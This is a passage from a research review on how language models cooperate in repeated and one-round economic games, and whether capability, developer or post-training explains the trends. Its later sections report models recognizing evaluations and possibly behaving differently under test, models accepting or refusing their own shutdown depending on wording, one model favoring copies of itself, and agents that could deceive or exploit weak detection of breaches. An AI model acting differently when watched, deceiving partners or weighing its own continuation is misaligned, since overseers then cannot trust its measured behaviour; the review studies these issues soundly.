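Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round in Pal and colleagues' study but in only 19.9% of rounds in Affonso's, where it cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation. It was also the most generous model in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game. Pal and colleagues used settings that make a model's answers nearly deterministic, whereas Affonso used a more random setting, more varied opponents and ten different games. These differences may explain the gap between Llama's results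 in the two studies, which is larger than the whole range across Affonso's 25 models.

Pal and colleagues also changed the models' behavior by adding one sentence to the prompt, "Maximize your own number of points". Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting nearly all the time, Llama used grim trigger, and GPT-5 kept a partly cooperative strategy. These models' default cooperation is therefore a poor guide to how they act for a user who asks them to win.

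### Does the developer matter more than size?

According to Affonso, the developer explains more of the variation in cooperation and trust than size, reasoning or generation does. A claim like this would normally rest on a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed, but the preprint doesn't report one. Affonso gives each developer's average and range, and writes in the notes on statistics that there are too few models per developer for a formal test. The averages also don't match the individual results. Anthropic's is given as 55.2%, but its six rates in the preprint average 60.2%.

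In a rough calculation from the published rates, differences between the seven developers' averages account for about 40% of the variance in cooperation, but grouping the 25 models at random into sets of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Splitting the models into two groups, the nine that played only against fixed strategies and the sixteen that also played each other, accounts for 36%, compared with about 4% for a random split. The nine are mostly larger models, so size may matter about as much as the developer. But the two groups also faced different opponents, and the preprint's data can't separate the effect of opponents from that of size.

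Anthropic's models are the strongest evidence that the developer makes a difference. Among the nine models tested in the same way, Anthropic's four all scored between 69.0% and 71.5%, while the highest of the other five scored 56.2%. If the order were random, those four would take the top four places only once in 126 times. However, they are closely related, so they hardly count as four independent cases. Among the other sixteen models, Anthropic's two versions of Haiku came fourth and fifth, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba.

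Outside Anthropic, knowing who developed a model helps little in predicting how much it cooperates. Cooperation ranges from 1.5% to 53.7% across OpenAI's eight models and from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's six. The wording of the models' explanations follows the same pattern. It differed 1.33 times as much between models from different developers as between models from the same developer, but the gap disappeared when Affonso left out Anthropic.

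Reasoning had little effect in these games. Switching on thinking lowered cooperation by half a point for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by two points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated almost six points more than its chat model V3. Li and Shirado found very large drops in cooperation for Google's and OpenAI's reasoning models, but their games lasted only one round, so a selfish player had no reason to cooperate.

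### Four newer models in an evolutionary test

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used a quite different method and also concluded that the developer is the strongest correlate of cooperation. Willis and colleagues had tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a 2025 benchmark based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and this study extends it to four newer models. As in the Willis group's larger simulation, each model writes its strategies as programs, here 25 each for an aggressive, a cooperative and a neutral attitude.

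Twelve agents, each drawing its strategies from one of the three attitudes, then play each other. At every step the simulation copies one agent, favoring those with higher payoffs, and removes another, until all twelve share an attitude. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over with the standard prompt. In the last column, each move also had a 10% chance of being reversed by mistake.

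| Model | 4 of 12 start aggressive | 8 of 12 start aggressive | 8 of 12, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 63% |

If payoffs made no difference, the aggressive attitude would take over in 33% of runs when it starts with four agents and in 67% when it starts with eight. It took over less often than that with every model, so selection favored the less aggressive attitudes. The newer Claude and GPT models resisted an aggressive majority better than the older ones when agents made no mistakes, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than its predecessor when they did.

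The evidence that developers matter most is weak here too. Zúñiga Bolívar tested the differences in the first column for the four newer models, and only those involving Gemini 3.1 Pro were significant, including its difference from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which comes from the same developer. Claude, GPT and Gemini Flash didn't differ significantly from each other. Zúñiga Bolívar also warns that each developer's model wrote the code for its own strategies, so programming skill could affect the results.

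The style of the prompt mattered more than the model. Besides the standard prompt, the benchmark has one that describes the game as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, and one that has the model criticize and rewrite its first strategy. With eight aggressive agents and no mistakes, the aggressive attitude took over in an average of 24% of runs with the standard prompt and about 51% with either alternative. The averages for the four newer models range only from 32% to 53%.

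Self-criticism had an especially large effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, raising aggressive takeovers from 12% to 59%. Zúñiga Bolívar sees this as a risk because a technique that improves strategies also made the aggressive ones more competitive. But the rewritten strategies were also less aggressive toward each other. When two of Claude's original aggressive agents played each other, each earned 1 point per round, the payoff for constant mutual defection. After the rewriting, each earned 2.4, compared with 3 for constant cooperation. A group taken over by the rewritten strategies would therefore be much better off than the word "aggressive" suggests.

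## What the comparisons cannot separate: capability, developer and training

The ideal test of whether capability affects cooperation would compare models that differ only in capability. The experiments so far have mostly used models that companies had already released, which also differ in developer, training, size and age. The goals in the agents' prompts also varied between experiments, so their results can differ for reasons that have little to do with the models.

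The table lists the six main experiments. The last column gives the result for the more capable, newer or reasoning models, depending on what each experiment compared.

| Experiment | Differences between models | Held fixed | Goal in the prompt | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues, shared resource | Developer, size, version | Game; developer within each family | Own income over many months | 16 | More cooperation in three of six families |
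| Vallinder and Hughes, donor game | Developer, size, training | Game | Own units; the best half survive | 3 | No clear relation |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, public goods | Reasoning training, developer, size | Game | None | 7 | Less cooperation |
| Yadav and colleagues, free help | Developer, size, reasoning training | Game | Group revenue | 8 | No clear relation |
| Tewolde and colleagues, four dilemmas | Developer, age, reasoning | Games and opponents | Own points | 6 | Less cooperation without enforcement, higher earnings with contracts or mediators |
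| Affonso, ten cooperation games | Developer, size, age | Games; opponents only within two groups of models | None in the sample prompt | 25 | Less in OpenAI's small models, more in Google's Flash models |

No experiment in the table kept the developer, the training and the goal fixed while capability changed. Piatti and colleagues came closest, because they tested several sizes or versions within each model family. Four of the experiments used eight models or fewer, too few to reliably detect even a fairly strong relation between capability and cooperation.

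### Opposite trends that cancel out

Averaging across developers can hide large changes. These are the cooperation rates that Affonso measured for three generations of OpenAI's mini models and three of Google's Flash models:

| | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI mini | 50.3% | 38.5% | 6.3% |
| Google Flash | 8.3% | 28.5% | 56.8% |
| Average | 29.3% | 33.5% | 31.6% |

Cooperation fell by 44 points in one line and rose by 48.5 in the other. The average never moved by more than about 4 points, so a researcher who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that cooperation had stayed the same.

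Pooling can also create a trend. A study that tested only one model from each column would find a steady fall, from 50.3% to 28.5% to 6.3%, if those models were GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. It would find a steady rise, from 8.3% to 38.5% to 56.8%, if they were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Both selections run from older to newer models and include both developers. With so few models per developer, a trend can depend entirely on which ones the researchers chose.

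### Three models of similar capability

Another approach is to hold capability nearly constant and see whether cooperation still varies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes a benchmark index called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Three of the models in Affonso's study score within 3 points of each other:

| Model | Capabilities index | Cooperation rate | 95% interval |
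|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | 56.2% | 47.3% to 65.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 71.5% | 63.8% to 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | 48.4% | 39.8% to 57.0% |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 all played only against fixed strategies, so they faced the same kinds of opponents. The gap between Gemini and GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance. The 23-point gap between Claude and GPT-5.4 is very unlikely to be due to chance, because it is about four times its standard error.

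Something other than general capability must therefore account for most of those 23 points. Capability could still matter, since a comparison that holds it fixed can't measure its effect. But if other influences are this large, a study across developers would need many models to detect a modest effect of capability.

### What a developer's name stands for

Differences between developers' models could have several causes, including the text a model learned from, its architecture, its post-training and the company's idea of how an assistant should behave. Small open models are useful for studying these causes because their sizes are public. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) compared three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*.

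The models played 121 one-round games that more than 500 people had played at a festival in Barcelona. Two cooperators always got 10 points each and two defectors got 5 each. Depending on the game, a player who defected alone got 5 to 15 points and a player who cooperated alone got 0 to 10. Some of the games are prisoner's dilemmas, while in others cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does.

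They then compared each model's pattern of cooperation across the games with the human pattern and with the Nash equilibrium.

| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Correlation with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.2% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.2% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.8% | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Llama played much like people, Qwen played close to the equilibrium, and Mistral did neither. Size clearly can't explain these differences, although models of equal size can still differ in capability.

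Qwen also cooperated more often than Llama, even though its choices were closer to a selfish player's. This is possible because a selfish player should cooperate in many of the 121 games, and the average cooperation rate at equilibrium is 50%. A high average over a mixed set of games may therefore reflect good selfish play as easily as generosity.

Llama's resemblance to people also depends partly on how the researchers collected its answers and which ones they kept. When Llama had to reply with only the label of its choice, its cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern became clear only after the researchers had Llama reason in steps and used a Qwen model to discard answers with mistakes in arithmetic or logic. They had also revised the prompt repeatedly until the answers seemed plausible.

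### What post-training does to a base model

The most direct way to test post-training is to compare a model before and after it. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, did this for seven open model lineages with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each lineage they tested three checkpoints, meaning saved versions of the model from different points in its training:

- The base model has only learned to predict text.
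- The fine-tuned model has also learned from example answers.
- The aligned model has had further training on preferences or rewards.

Copies of each checkpoint played each other for 200 rounds. The prompt specified a 99% chance of another round and included an instruction to pursue long-run payoff. The table shows cooperation when agents could see the last forty rounds, averaged here over the four payoff levels in each game.

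| Game | Base | Fine-tuned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Commons | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Donation | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma (one volunteer is enough) | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance (a project needs enough contributors) | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Cooperation was lower after post-training in all five games, and most of the drop occurred by the fine-tuned stage. Post-training also enlarged the memory curse, the tendency to cooperate less when more past rounds are visible. Going from two visible rounds to forty lowered cooperation by about 1 point for base models, 8 for fine-tuned ones and 11 for aligned ones.

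Even this comparison changes more than disposition. In the donation game, base models cooperated 53% to 54% of the time whether a gift brought the other two players 2.4 times its cost or only 1.1 times, as we would expect if they ignored the payoffs and chose nearly at random. Post-trained models generally responded more to changes in the payoffs, so part of the drop in cooperation may come from a better understanding of the game.

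Better understanding probably isn't the whole explanation. Base models cooperated far more than half the time in the volunteer's dilemma and the assurance game, so they weren't choosing at random there. The post-trained models also earned less than the base models in the public goods and donation games, even though their instructions were to aim for long-run payoff.

The one clear exception was the traveler's dilemma, where naming a high price is the cooperative choice. Post-trained models named higher prices than base models in that game. The models in all seven lineages are small, so the results may not apply to the post-training that Anthropic or OpenAI gives its largest models.

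Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, used far more models but asked a different question. They tested how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-round games, however, the post-trained model predicted better about four times as often as the base model did, and its predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium.

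This fits the idea that post-training moves models toward textbook answers and away from the retaliation and reciprocity of real repeated play. But a model can predict that people will defect and still cooperate itself, so the result is weak evidence of how any of these models would play.

### Reasoning, size and release date

Reasoning training usually comes with other changes, such as a new base model or a different size, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Comparing the same model with its thinking mode on and off avoids most of this problem. In Affonso's study, turning thinking on improved the scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in games of strategic depth but barely changed how much they cooperated.

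Size and release date can lead to opposite conclusions when they stand in for capability, as four of OpenAI's models show:

| | Nano (smaller) | Mini (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15.1% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 (newer) | 1.5% | 6.3% |

The larger model cooperated more in both generations, by 23 and 5 points. The newer model cooperated less at both sizes, by 14 and 32 points. In these results, cooperation rises with capability if capability is measured by size and falls if it is measured by release date.

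These four models had the same developer and faced the same kinds of opponents, so the comparison is cleaner than most. But the GPT-5 models normally reason before they answer, and the GPT-4.1 models don't. The drop between generations could come from reasoning, other changes to the training, or both.

### A model that follows instructions better

The goal in the prompt can produce a trend even if the models' dispositions never change. Suppose a model acts on the stated goal in a share *f* of its decisions, and otherwise cooperates at its usual rate *g*. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma where the prompt says to maximize your own points, acting on the goal means defecting, so the model's cooperation rate is

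(1 − *f*)*g*.

If the prompt says to maximize the group's points instead, acting on the goal means cooperating, and the rate is

*f* + (1 − *f*)*g*.

Suppose *g* is 60% for every model, but a stronger model follows instructions more reliably, so *f* rises from 30% to 90%. Cooperation then falls from 42% to 6% under the selfish goal and rises from 72% to 96% under the group goal, even though *g* stays the same.

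Better instruction-following could explain much of the drop in one-round cooperation from GPT-4o to the newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested, since every agent was told to maximize its own points. It also fits the success of the stronger models in GovSim, where agents earn more in the long run by showing restraint. It doesn't explain why o3 did worse than o3-mini when Yadav and colleagues told both to maximize the group's revenue, because a model that follows instructions better should have done better there.

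A model's role can give it a goal even when the prompt states none. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), six models played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. The average offer ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

They also varied whether the model was dividing its own money or advising a person. The table gives their estimates of the share offered to another AI when $10 was at stake.

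| | Own money | Advising a person |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 20% |

The larger model was more generous than the smaller one when dividing its own money, but far less generous when dividing someone else's. The two models come from slightly different versions of Llama, so size isn't the only difference between them.

### The units and the language of the game

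Cooperation can change even when the goal and the strategic problem stay the same. Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number doesn't change the best choice, just as counting in cents instead of dollars wouldn't. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' choices also stay the same.

Two copies of a model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma that the prompt described as a criminal interrogation. The payoffs were penalties of 0, 2, 6 or 10, which the agents had to minimize. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and wrote the prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, for 10,000 games in total.

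| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |

Grok has both the lowest and the highest rate of the five models, so it would rank last in an experiment that used one scale and first in an experiment that used another. The average over all five models varied by only 15 points, because their rates often moved in opposite directions. The same cancellation occurs in the OpenAI and Google example, but here the games differ only in their units.

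The effect of scale also depended on the language, with English producing the largest swings in four of the five models. The researchers warn against attributing these differences to language itself. The Chinese and Arabic prompts described penalties but told the agents to maximize a reward, so an agent that took the instruction literally would have had the wrong goal.

Each agent was also told that it was either cooperative or selfish, and this often had the opposite of the intended effect. Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told they were selfish, at the two smallest scales and on average across the larger ones. Claude and Gemini did so only at the two smallest scales. The interrogation story may be part of the reason, since a "cooperative" suspect could be one who confesses and betrays the partner, but that wouldn't explain why the effect changes with the size of the penalties.

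Most studies use one set of payoffs and one wording, so the trends they find might not hold under others. A newer model that scores 20 points higher than its predecessor in such a study might score below it if the payoffs were larger. Affonso planned versions with other goals, stories and personalities but didn't run them at scale.

### What holds up within one family or one model

A defender of the capability trends could reply that comparing models from the same family, or the same model with more or less reasoning, already avoids the worst of these problems. All models in any one experiment also have the same goal.

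Some results hold up even though capability, developer and training are often hard to separate. In GovSim, cooperation rose with size within the Claude 3 and Qwen families, so differences between developers can't explain those increases. Li and Shirado made GPT-4o much less generous in a one-round game by having it write out its reasoning, so differences between models can't explain that change. In both generations of OpenAI's small models, the larger model cooperated more. Among small open models, cooperation fell after post-training, on average across seven lineages.

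But each of these results covers a narrow set of conditions. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) found that even a comparison within one family can depend entirely on the prompt. In a 50-round prisoner's dilemma with actions named Cooperate and Defect, Llama-3-8B defected in almost every round and Llama-3-70B cooperated in every round. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning first, the difference disappeared because the larger model also defected nearly every time. With neutral names for the actions, no model cooperated constantly in any of the dilemmas.

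They also changed the choice of the smaller model, Llama-3-8B, directly by adjusting its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) along a single direction. This moved the model smoothly from certain defection to near-certain cooperation, and its text stayed fluent. So in at least one model, cooperation can change this much without retraining or any obvious loss of ability, although the researchers checked fluency, not benchmark performance.

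These comparisons don't support any general claim that more capable models cooperate more, that they cooperate less, or that reasoning models free-ride.

### Experiments that would isolate capability

The best design would compare checkpoints from one training run. A developer would save the base model at several points during its initial training, give each checkpoint the same post-training and have them all play the same games. Later checkpoints would be more capable, but all would share a developer, an architecture and a post-training method. Researchers would need to test separately whether each checkpoint understands the rules, because an early one might look fairly cooperative just by choosing at random.

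Comparing different sizes of one base model with the same data and post-training would be nearly as good. The family comparisons are meant to be similar, but in those researchers have to assume that the post-training was identical, and here they would know.

The next comparison would give a single base model several kinds of post-training. This would measure the effect of training rather than capability, provided the versions scored about the same on benchmarks. Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily, already uses this approach. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) followed the open model OLMo-3-7B through its post-training and found that sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the stage where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The increase depended on which pairs the developers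 used.

Combining the two approaches would be more informative than using either alone. Researchers could, for example, apply three kinds of post-training to each of four checkpoints, producing twelve models. If cooperation rose with capability under all three kinds, capability would be the likely cause. If it rose under one and fell under another, the effect of capability would depend on the post-training.

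In any of these designs, researchers should vary the goal, the action labels and the size of the payoffs. They should also show every model the same history of past moves, as Liu and colleagues did in separate tests, so that a model's result doesn't depend on how its partners played. Running the games is cheap, and Affonso's whole dataset cost $1,950. The main expense would be training the models.

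Switching one model's reasoning on and off ranks lower because it changes only one aspect of capability. But it costs very little and works with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain.

Registering predictions before a model's release does the least to isolate a cause, but it most directly tests whether a trend can forecast anything. Cera Palatsi and colleagues have registered predictions of how people will play 320 games that nobody has tried. Researchers could do the same for models by publishing the expected cooperation rate of the next Gemini Flash or GPT mini, along with the exact prompts and opponents. Extrapolating from earlier models gives a predicted rate of almost zero for the next GPT mini and about 80% for the next Gemini Flash.

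## From present models to much more capable ones: does the inference hold?

A forecast about much more capable agents, based on the experiments so far, needs four premises:

1. Cooperation changes with capability among the models that researchers have tested.
2. Capability causes the change.
3. The cause keeps operating in models more capable than any of these.
4. The games resemble the situations that future agents will face.

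The first premise holds in some games and model families, though the direction of the trend differs between them. The second is doubtful because developer, training and instructions vary along with capability. Even if both were true, the forecast could still fail because the trend might not continue, just as children grow taller with age but stop growing by adulthood. The rest of this section covers the last two premises.

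### Competence has a ceiling

Suppose an agent is able to work out and carry out the cooperative action in a share *c* of cases, and chooses it in a share *w* of the cases where it is able to. Here *c* stands for competence and *w* for willingness, which depends on the agent's cooperative disposition but also on its goal and incentives. If the agent never cooperates by accident, its cooperation rate is competence times willingness, or

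*cw*.

With *w* at 80%, raising *c* from 30% to 60% doubles cooperation from 24% to 48%. But *c* can't go above 100%, so cooperation can't go above 80%, however capable the agent becomes. Once *c* reaches 100%, only a change in willingness can affect cooperation.

Weak agents do sometimes cooperate by accident or habit, as Llama-2 13B apparently did when it kept the shared house clean. If an agent that doesn't understand the game still cooperates at a rate *h*, its overall rate is

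*cw* + (1 − *c*)*h* = *h* + *c*(*w* − *h*).

Greater competence now raises cooperation if *w* is above *h* and lowers it if *w* is below *h*. The table uses invented numbers. In the fishing game, *h* is 0% and *w* is 80%. In the one-round dilemma, where a selfish agent has a reason to defect, *h* is 50% and *w* is 10%.

| Model generation | Competence | Cooperation, fishing game | Cooperation, one-round dilemma |
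|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 75% | 60% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 80% | 10% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 10% |

The same growth in competence produces a rising trend in one game and a falling trend in the other. A straight line through the first four generations wrongly predicts 100% for the fifth in the game with the rising trend and 0% in the other.

Real models can be competent to cooperate without being willing to. Van Duijn and colleagues describe experiments in which GPT-4 played a repeated game where two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. People usually take turns. GPT-4 could predict this pattern when asked, but it chose its own preferred option in every round. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) draw a related distinction between how much agents want to cooperate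 and whether they have what cooperation requires, which includes outside conditions, such as a way to communicate, as well as the agents' own abilities.

The ceiling applies to a particular task. Good models are close to 100% competence on the easy version of the fishing game, but they may be well below that on a harder task. If future agents keep meeting harder problems, greater competence could keep helping for a long time, which is a fair reason to expect some of the upward trends to continue. But we can't infer from this how often agents will choose to cooperate once they understand the problem.

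### How far current models are beyond the tested range

Most of the models in the earlier comparisons are no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scores 167 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 11 points above GPT-5.4. Epoch AI estimates progress at 14 points a year, so the gap is roughly nine months of progress.

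That isn't a huge distance on the index, since the tested models already span about 30 points, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4. But nobody has shown that a one-point increase corresponds to the same change in cooperation at 165 as at 130.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, uses a different scale. It rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview has one of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so METR can't reliably measure how much further the newest models have advanced.

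Some cooperation tests do include newer models. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and five open models. Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's benchmark index in late September 2026, so these experiments extend to about the current limit of capability, although they don't include GPT-6 Astra.

Five copies of a model move around a small map and collect apples. There are two games:

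- In OpenCleanup, apples grow only while a shared river is clean enough. Cleaning earns nothing and takes time away from collecting. Each kind of waste needs particular pairs of tools, and the agents have to discover which ones.
- In OpenHarvest, apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby. The agents have to discover which colors and stages of ripeness pay best and regrow fastest.

Each game has more than 57 million possible sets of hidden rules, so a model can't have memorized the right moves. The agents play five trials of up to 400 steps under the same rules and carry a short list of lessons from one trial to the next. They see only their own rewards and can't talk to each other.

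To measure how widely a team shares the cleaning, Guo and colleagues use the effective number of cleaners,

1/(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*₅²),

where each *s* is one agent's share of the work. The result is 5 if all five agents clean equally. If one agent does 60% and the others do 10% each, it is 2.5.

This number fell over the trials for nearly every model. Agents noticed that others were cleaning and decided to rely on them. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna cleaned less in later trials and earned less as a result. Claude Opus 5.5 shared the work most widely, though its number also fell. Capability doesn't explain the whole ranking, because the open Gemma 4 31B also kept both cleaning and earnings high, while the two GPT-6 models did not.

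In OpenHarvest, every team ate the last apple before the end of every trial. The GPT models stripped the trees early each time. Claude Opus 5.5 made the apples last much longer because it worked out that waiting would let them regrow. Despite understanding this, its agents became less willing to hold back. From the third trial on, almost all of them concluded that restraint wouldn't benefit them because the others would take whatever they left.

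Guo and colleagues conclude that stronger models only delay these failures. The evidence is thin because each model played each game under only three sets of rules. The models also weren't allowed to communicate, which ruled out the kind of agreement that usually prevented overfishing in GovSim. The results are a reason not to assume that the newest models will cooperate by default, but they don't show what those models would do if they could talk or sign a contract.

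### What greater ability could do to willingness

In the model so far, willingness stays fixed as competence rises. But a more capable agent might also become more or less willing to cooperate, because it sees more of the consequences and has more options.

The optimistic argument is that conflict wastes resources, and capable agents should be good at avoiding waste. They can foresee the collapse of a shared resource, check whether others have kept their word, write contracts that cover more situations and remember their own commitments. They may also be better at judging whom to trust. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, reasoning models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged cooperation scores of 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. Agents that distinguish between partners this well make exploitation unprofitable. When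 Tewolde and colleagues gave selfish agents contracts and mediators, recent models mostly used them well.

The pessimistic argument starts from the same abilities. An agent that can write a better contract can also find loopholes in one. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) warns that cooperative capabilities can also serve harmful ends. Understanding what others want helps an agent propose a fair deal, but also deceive or threaten them. An agent that can make binding commitments can use them for blackmail as well as for promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) includes selection pressures and problems of commitment and trust among the main sources of risk. Owners will tend to keep the agents that earn them more, whether or not they are good for everyone else.

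A simple condition shows why these arguments don't settle the direction. Suppose breaking an agreement brings a gain *g*, others detect the breach with probability *p*, and an agent that they catch loses *l*. A selfish agent keeps the agreement if

*pl* ≥ *g*.

Suppose an agent gains *g* = 1 by breaking an agreement and then loses *l* = 3 if it is detected. It keeps the agreement if the chance of detection, *p*, is at least one third. Better monitoring might raise *p* from 30% to 60%, which would be enough. But if the agent also discovers a breach worth 2, the threshold rises to two thirds, and 60% is too low. Better deception would also lower *p*. General capability improves monitoring, deception and the search for profitable breaches together, so the outcome depends on which improves most.

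Whether future agents cooperate also depends on the rules they interact under. The evolutionary simulations described earlier favored cooperation among partners who could respond to each other and selfishness in large anonymous groups. Future agents could face either situation, or a mix of the two, and their capability alone won't determine which.

### Do the games resemble the situations that matter?

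Language models' training text includes a great deal of discussion of the prisoner's dilemma. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that agents cooperate as much as they do because this text treats cooperation as the right thing to do. On this view, their cooperation is fragile because they were never at risk and haven't learned to deal with new kinds of defection. The paper acknowledges a rival explanation it hasn't tested, that the agents behave alike only because they all lack distinct backgrounds and preferences.

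*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that models reason rather than rely on memorization. Its evidence comes from tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where models met other language models in situations that earlier tournaments couldn't have contained, and played in recognizably different styles. Both findings count against simple recall of moves. But a model could reason well about a new opponent and still take its idea of how one ought to play from its training text, and different training could produce different styles.

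Changing the story around a game only partly keeps models from recognizing it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe by describing the board and moves in other terms. Models named the original game in many of their reasoning summaries when the disguise was mild and much less often when it was stronger. Tic-tac-toe isn't a social dilemma, but a public goods game is probably no harder to recognize when the prompt only renames the actions A0 and A1.

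Models can also recognize that they are being tested, whatever the game. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the classifier could tell them apart more than 70% of the time for each of the six. The paper also cites evidence that this recognition grows with model size.

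If models behave differently when they recognize a test, improving recognition could create a false trend. Suppose every model cooperates 90% of the time when it recognizes a test and 50% otherwise. If recognition rises from 10% to 90% over several generations, measured cooperation rises from 54% to 86%, even though cooperation outside tests hasn't changed. The false trend could equally be downward if models play more selfishly when they recognize a test.

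Perrault and Wilder's experiment gives some idea of how large the effect might be. They told GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 that they were running on a platform where every model must pay 10 credits per round or be shut down. Each model then chose between packages of tasks that paid different amounts to itself and to another model. In one version, they told the model in the prompt that this was an evaluation, that the evaluation would be repeated many times, and that success meant a high average number of credits.

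GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became much less cooperative in this version. Claude Fable 5.1, which had been generous to nearly everyone, began to favor copies of itself. Knowing about the test may not explain these changes, because the same prompt also gave the models a goal. A cleaner version would announce the evaluation and leave out the measure of success.

The researchers also counted how often the models' written reasoning or explanations mentioned a test or simulation:

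| Model | Standard version | Told that it is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 19% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 29% |

GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned the evaluation in only 4 of 400 responses across all versions. All three models often didn't mention it even when the prompt had just told them about it, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence that a model takes the scenario to be real.

Low stakes are harder to fix. Experimenters can pay people real money, but a model has no use for the points in a game, and multiplying them by a thousand only changes the numbers in the prompt. Perrault and Wilder point out that it isn't clear what models want, if anything. They tried letting models choose tasks the models seemed to prefer, a reward that the experimenters at least didn't invent. The decisions of an agent that manages its owner's money would have real consequences for the owner, and developers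 may train the agent on those results.

Finally, most of the experiments use groups of identical copies, which share habits and so can settle on the same rule more easily. Guo and colleagues ran mixed groups in which five different models each controlled one agent. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two others almost stopped. The group did well, but Claude earned far less than it had among its own copies. In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped holding back, and the apples ran out as quickly as they did for the less restrained models. One cooperative agent could maintain the river in OpenCleanup by working harder, but it couldn't protect the apples in OpenHarvest while four others were eating them.

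Similarity among agents can also be harmful. If ten copies of a model want a service that can handle five at a time, and the same reasoning leads them all to use it at the same moment, they will overload it. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that "stronger" models can make group outcomes worse when resources are limited, and links this to research in which similarly trained agents converged on correlated strategies.

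The effect of describing another agent as a copy can depend on the wording. Perrault and Wilder offered GPT-5.6 Sol a package that would shut it down but give the other agent 10,000 extra credits. It usually accepted when the prompt called the other agent its "continuation" and almost never when the prompt called it a "fork", although both descriptions said that the other agent duplicated its entire context. Self-play results may therefore depend on what the agents believe about their partners and on the experimenter's choice of words.

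### Do game scores predict teamwork?

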